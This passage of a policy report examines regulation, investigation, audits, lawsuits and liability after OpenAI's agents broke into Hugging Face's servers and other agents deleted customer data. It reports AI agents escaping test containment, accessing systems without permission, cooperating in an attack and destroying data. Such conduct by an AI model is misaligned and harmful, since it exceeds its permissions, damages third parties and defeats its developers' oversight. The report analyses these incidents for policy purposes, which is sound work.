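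Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice for these companies gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Hugging Face break-in looks like such a breach. However, the Act mainly governs models on the European market, and METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, so their involvement would be a firmer basis for the duty to report. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses open questions with European policymakers, including who is responsible for harm during testing.

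None of these rules requires the developer to tell the victim. Data-breach laws can require notice to people whose personal information has leaked, but the duty usually falls on the organisation that held the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude models entered hadn't noticed the intrusions. Requiring developers to promptly tell the owner of any system their agent had entered would fill this gap, and it would take little work compared with the searches that developers already run.

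### METR's terms at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) sets out the terms of METR's review. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra went to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. The second invitation was to give them a fuller set of transcripts after METR had noted gaps.

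| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Dates in scope | 26 June to 13 July, as set by OpenAI |
| Records | More than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning |
| Out of scope | Earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes |
| Payment | None, but METR used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models |
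| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't public |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and Blumenthal's letter also refers to a single week of data. METR's own account is the better source for the agreed dates. But nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later, so the critics are nearly right about what it could examine.

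METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI used its right to redact and allowed only 30 of them in the public version. It also removed some details of how it had trained the research model. In return, METR could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without the text acknowledging it, and METR stated that OpenAI had not. This safeguard is useful because readers at least learn whether something is missing.

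Before the visits, METR had said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder, which adds that the work could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR read many transcripts and questioned staff, but it couldn't investigate whether the agents' training had taught them to cooperate in this way. Because there was so much to read, METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule it out.

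The largest omission is OpenAI's handling of the incident, which METR's terms didn't cover. OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July is central to whether it was at fault, and the public has only OpenAI's own account of that decision.

### A public investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, according to the summary of their argument in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They would model it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and train derailments. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records. No agency has both the authority and the expertise to do this for AI. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's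 consent.

They would also limit the new body. It could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, and the investigation would cover only the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a company didn't face several investigations at once.

OpenAI's answers to Congress support their case. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs and called its 31 August reply insufficient because the company had not released them. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened his own inquiry, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company may have good reasons to keep logs from the public, since they can show others how to repeat an attack, but those reasons are much weaker when an investigator has a legal duty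 to keep the logs secret.

Evidence also has to be preserved until an investigator can examine it. On 6 July, a day before it restarted the tests, OpenAI replaced the internal service that agents had used to exchange messages. The repair was sensible at the time, but it erased the messages stored there. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's House office.

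The main arguments for voluntary review are speed and candour. METR's team was at OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed its role, and OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts before its own investigation had finished. A company facing a government investigator might route every question through its lawyers, or train its staff to write less down. A new agency would also have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can do this work.

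The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents without assigning blame, and US law bars litigants from using its reports in suits for damages. A body that investigated AI incidents under the same rule would give companies less reason to withhold information, although victims who wanted to sue would have to gather their own evidence.

METR's own account gives one of the best reasons to make outside investigation compulsory. METR writes that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that while drafting and negotiating redactions it was aware that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but any investigator that needs an invitation will have the same problem. Voluntary review is still worth having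 for lesser incidents and for the first weeks after a serious one. The questions that OpenAI put out of scope probably need an investigator who can act without the company's invitation.

### Audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI had no reliable way to pass a warning from one team to the people running tests. But an audit of a company's safety practices would be unlikely to reconstruct a particular break-in, and because audits follow a yearly schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong, one could easily come eleven months after the incident.

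Federal proposals go further. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in July six members of the House proposed independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Blumenthal and Hawley want the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for advanced AI. Reason (2025) quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who calls their bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." Ball's objection applies to any scheme that requires developers to get approval before release, but it is much weaker against audits that only check whether a company does what it has promised.

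The White House prefers voluntary commitments, and AI executives signed one there on 29 September that included "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which also reported the signing. A company that breaks it would face embarrassment at most.

### The hearing and Hawley's bill

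A day later, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The company told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

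Hawley's bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Early on 1 October, Roll Call described the bill as upcoming. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced it by that afternoon, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

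Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law offers some ways to hold companies responsible. A victim could bring a product-liability claim or sue for negligence, which means proving that the company was careless. Regulators could use the laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Criminal law is harder to apply because hacking offences often require proof of intent, and lawmakers wrote them with human offenders in mind.

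Ohm also recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody proves it was careless. According to Liu, Ohm would apply this when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Neither PocketOS nor Hugging Face would qualify, so both would have to rely on ordinary liability rules, which Ohm expects to produce "a lot of confusing case law" unless Congress acts.

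### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Some of that case law may come from a lawsuit that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

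Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on two California laws. Section 502 of the Penal Code forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone else to access it, without permission. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, new in 2026, stops a defendant who developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

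The second law removes an excuse, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. The hardest part will probably be proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Fortune reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own timeline supports part of this, since staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. But a court might require proof that OpenAI knew the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, not just that agents sometimes escaped. LASST may also have to show that it can sue over a break-in at another organisation.

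OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST is seeking a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It isn't asking for damages, so even if it won completely, Hugging Face would get no money from the suit for the machines it had to rebuild.

### Should developers pay?

The argument for making developers pay has four premises:

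1. The developer decides how to train, test and release a model, so it can prevent more of the harm than anyone else.
2. The outsiders whom an agent harms didn't choose the agent or agree to its risks.
3. If the developer doesn't pay, those outsiders bear the loss.
4. A developer that expects to pay will take more care.

The Hugging Face case fits all four well. OpenAI built the models, chose the test and ran the agents, so no customer could share the blame. Hugging Face had no part in the test and paid for the cleanup.

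Users' own mistakes are a serious objection to the first premise. At PocketOS, a powerful key was stored in a file, and the company had no recent backup that it could reach. A rule that made Anthropic pay for everything would give customers less reason to fix such problems. But a court doesn't have to blame only one party, because American courts routinely divide damages according to each party's share of the fault. Hawley's split between reckless design and reckless deployment follows the same idea. It would require recklessness, though, which is worse than ordinary carelessness, and few of the companies involved in the known deletions were clearly reckless.

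Contracts weaken the second premise when the victim is a customer. Software companies usually limit their liability to a business customer, often to about what the customer paid in the past year. PocketOS might therefore recover very little even from a supplier plainly at fault. Such a limit is defensible if the customer understood the risk and got a lower price for accepting it, but that is doubtful when the advertising promised guardrails. The car rental firms had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic limiting their claims, but US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

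Several proposals try to help such third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) adds that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Act would cover the Hugging Face break-in and perhaps the rental firms' losses. PocketOS's own claim is less certain because the company chose to use the agent.

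Several senators argued at a Senate hearing that liability would give companies more reason to prevent rogue attacks, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. Critics agree that liability changes behaviour but object to the result. *Reason* complains that developers would spend more time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" before release. Republican senators and the Democrat Gary Peters worried at the hearing about falling behind China. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which tightly restricts its internet, would let rogue agents operate freely.

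Liability is meant to slow developers down somewhat, so the question is how much. Suppose one agent session in a million did $100,000 of damage. Paying for all of it would cost the developer ten cents a session, which would hardly stop anyone from building agents. If the cost were ten dollars a session, agents would be doing so much damage that slowing down might be right. Nobody knows the real number, and that uncertainty alone could make insurance expensive, which would hurt small developers more than OpenAI.

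Liability also works only if victims find out who harmed them. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered might never have known they had a claim if Anthropic hadn't searched its records. If developers have to pay for every incident they find, they have a reason not to look. Lawmakers who want developers to pay should therefore also require them to search their records and notify victims, and should penalise concealment more heavily than an incident reported promptly.

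As of 4 December 2026, neither the SAFE AI Act nor the two rival frontier AI bills that Transformer compares with it had become law. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. A Senate draft from September instead combined a duty of care for AI companies with a provision overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its wording, such a provision could cancel California's reporting deadline and its ban on blaming the AI. If the federal duty were weak, victims could then be worse off than they are now.

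The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, told Jahangir that this had left gaps. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills some of them for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets individuals claim for destroyed data, but not for data they use professionally. A person whose agent erased family photographs might therefore have a claim, but a company in PocketOS's position would not.
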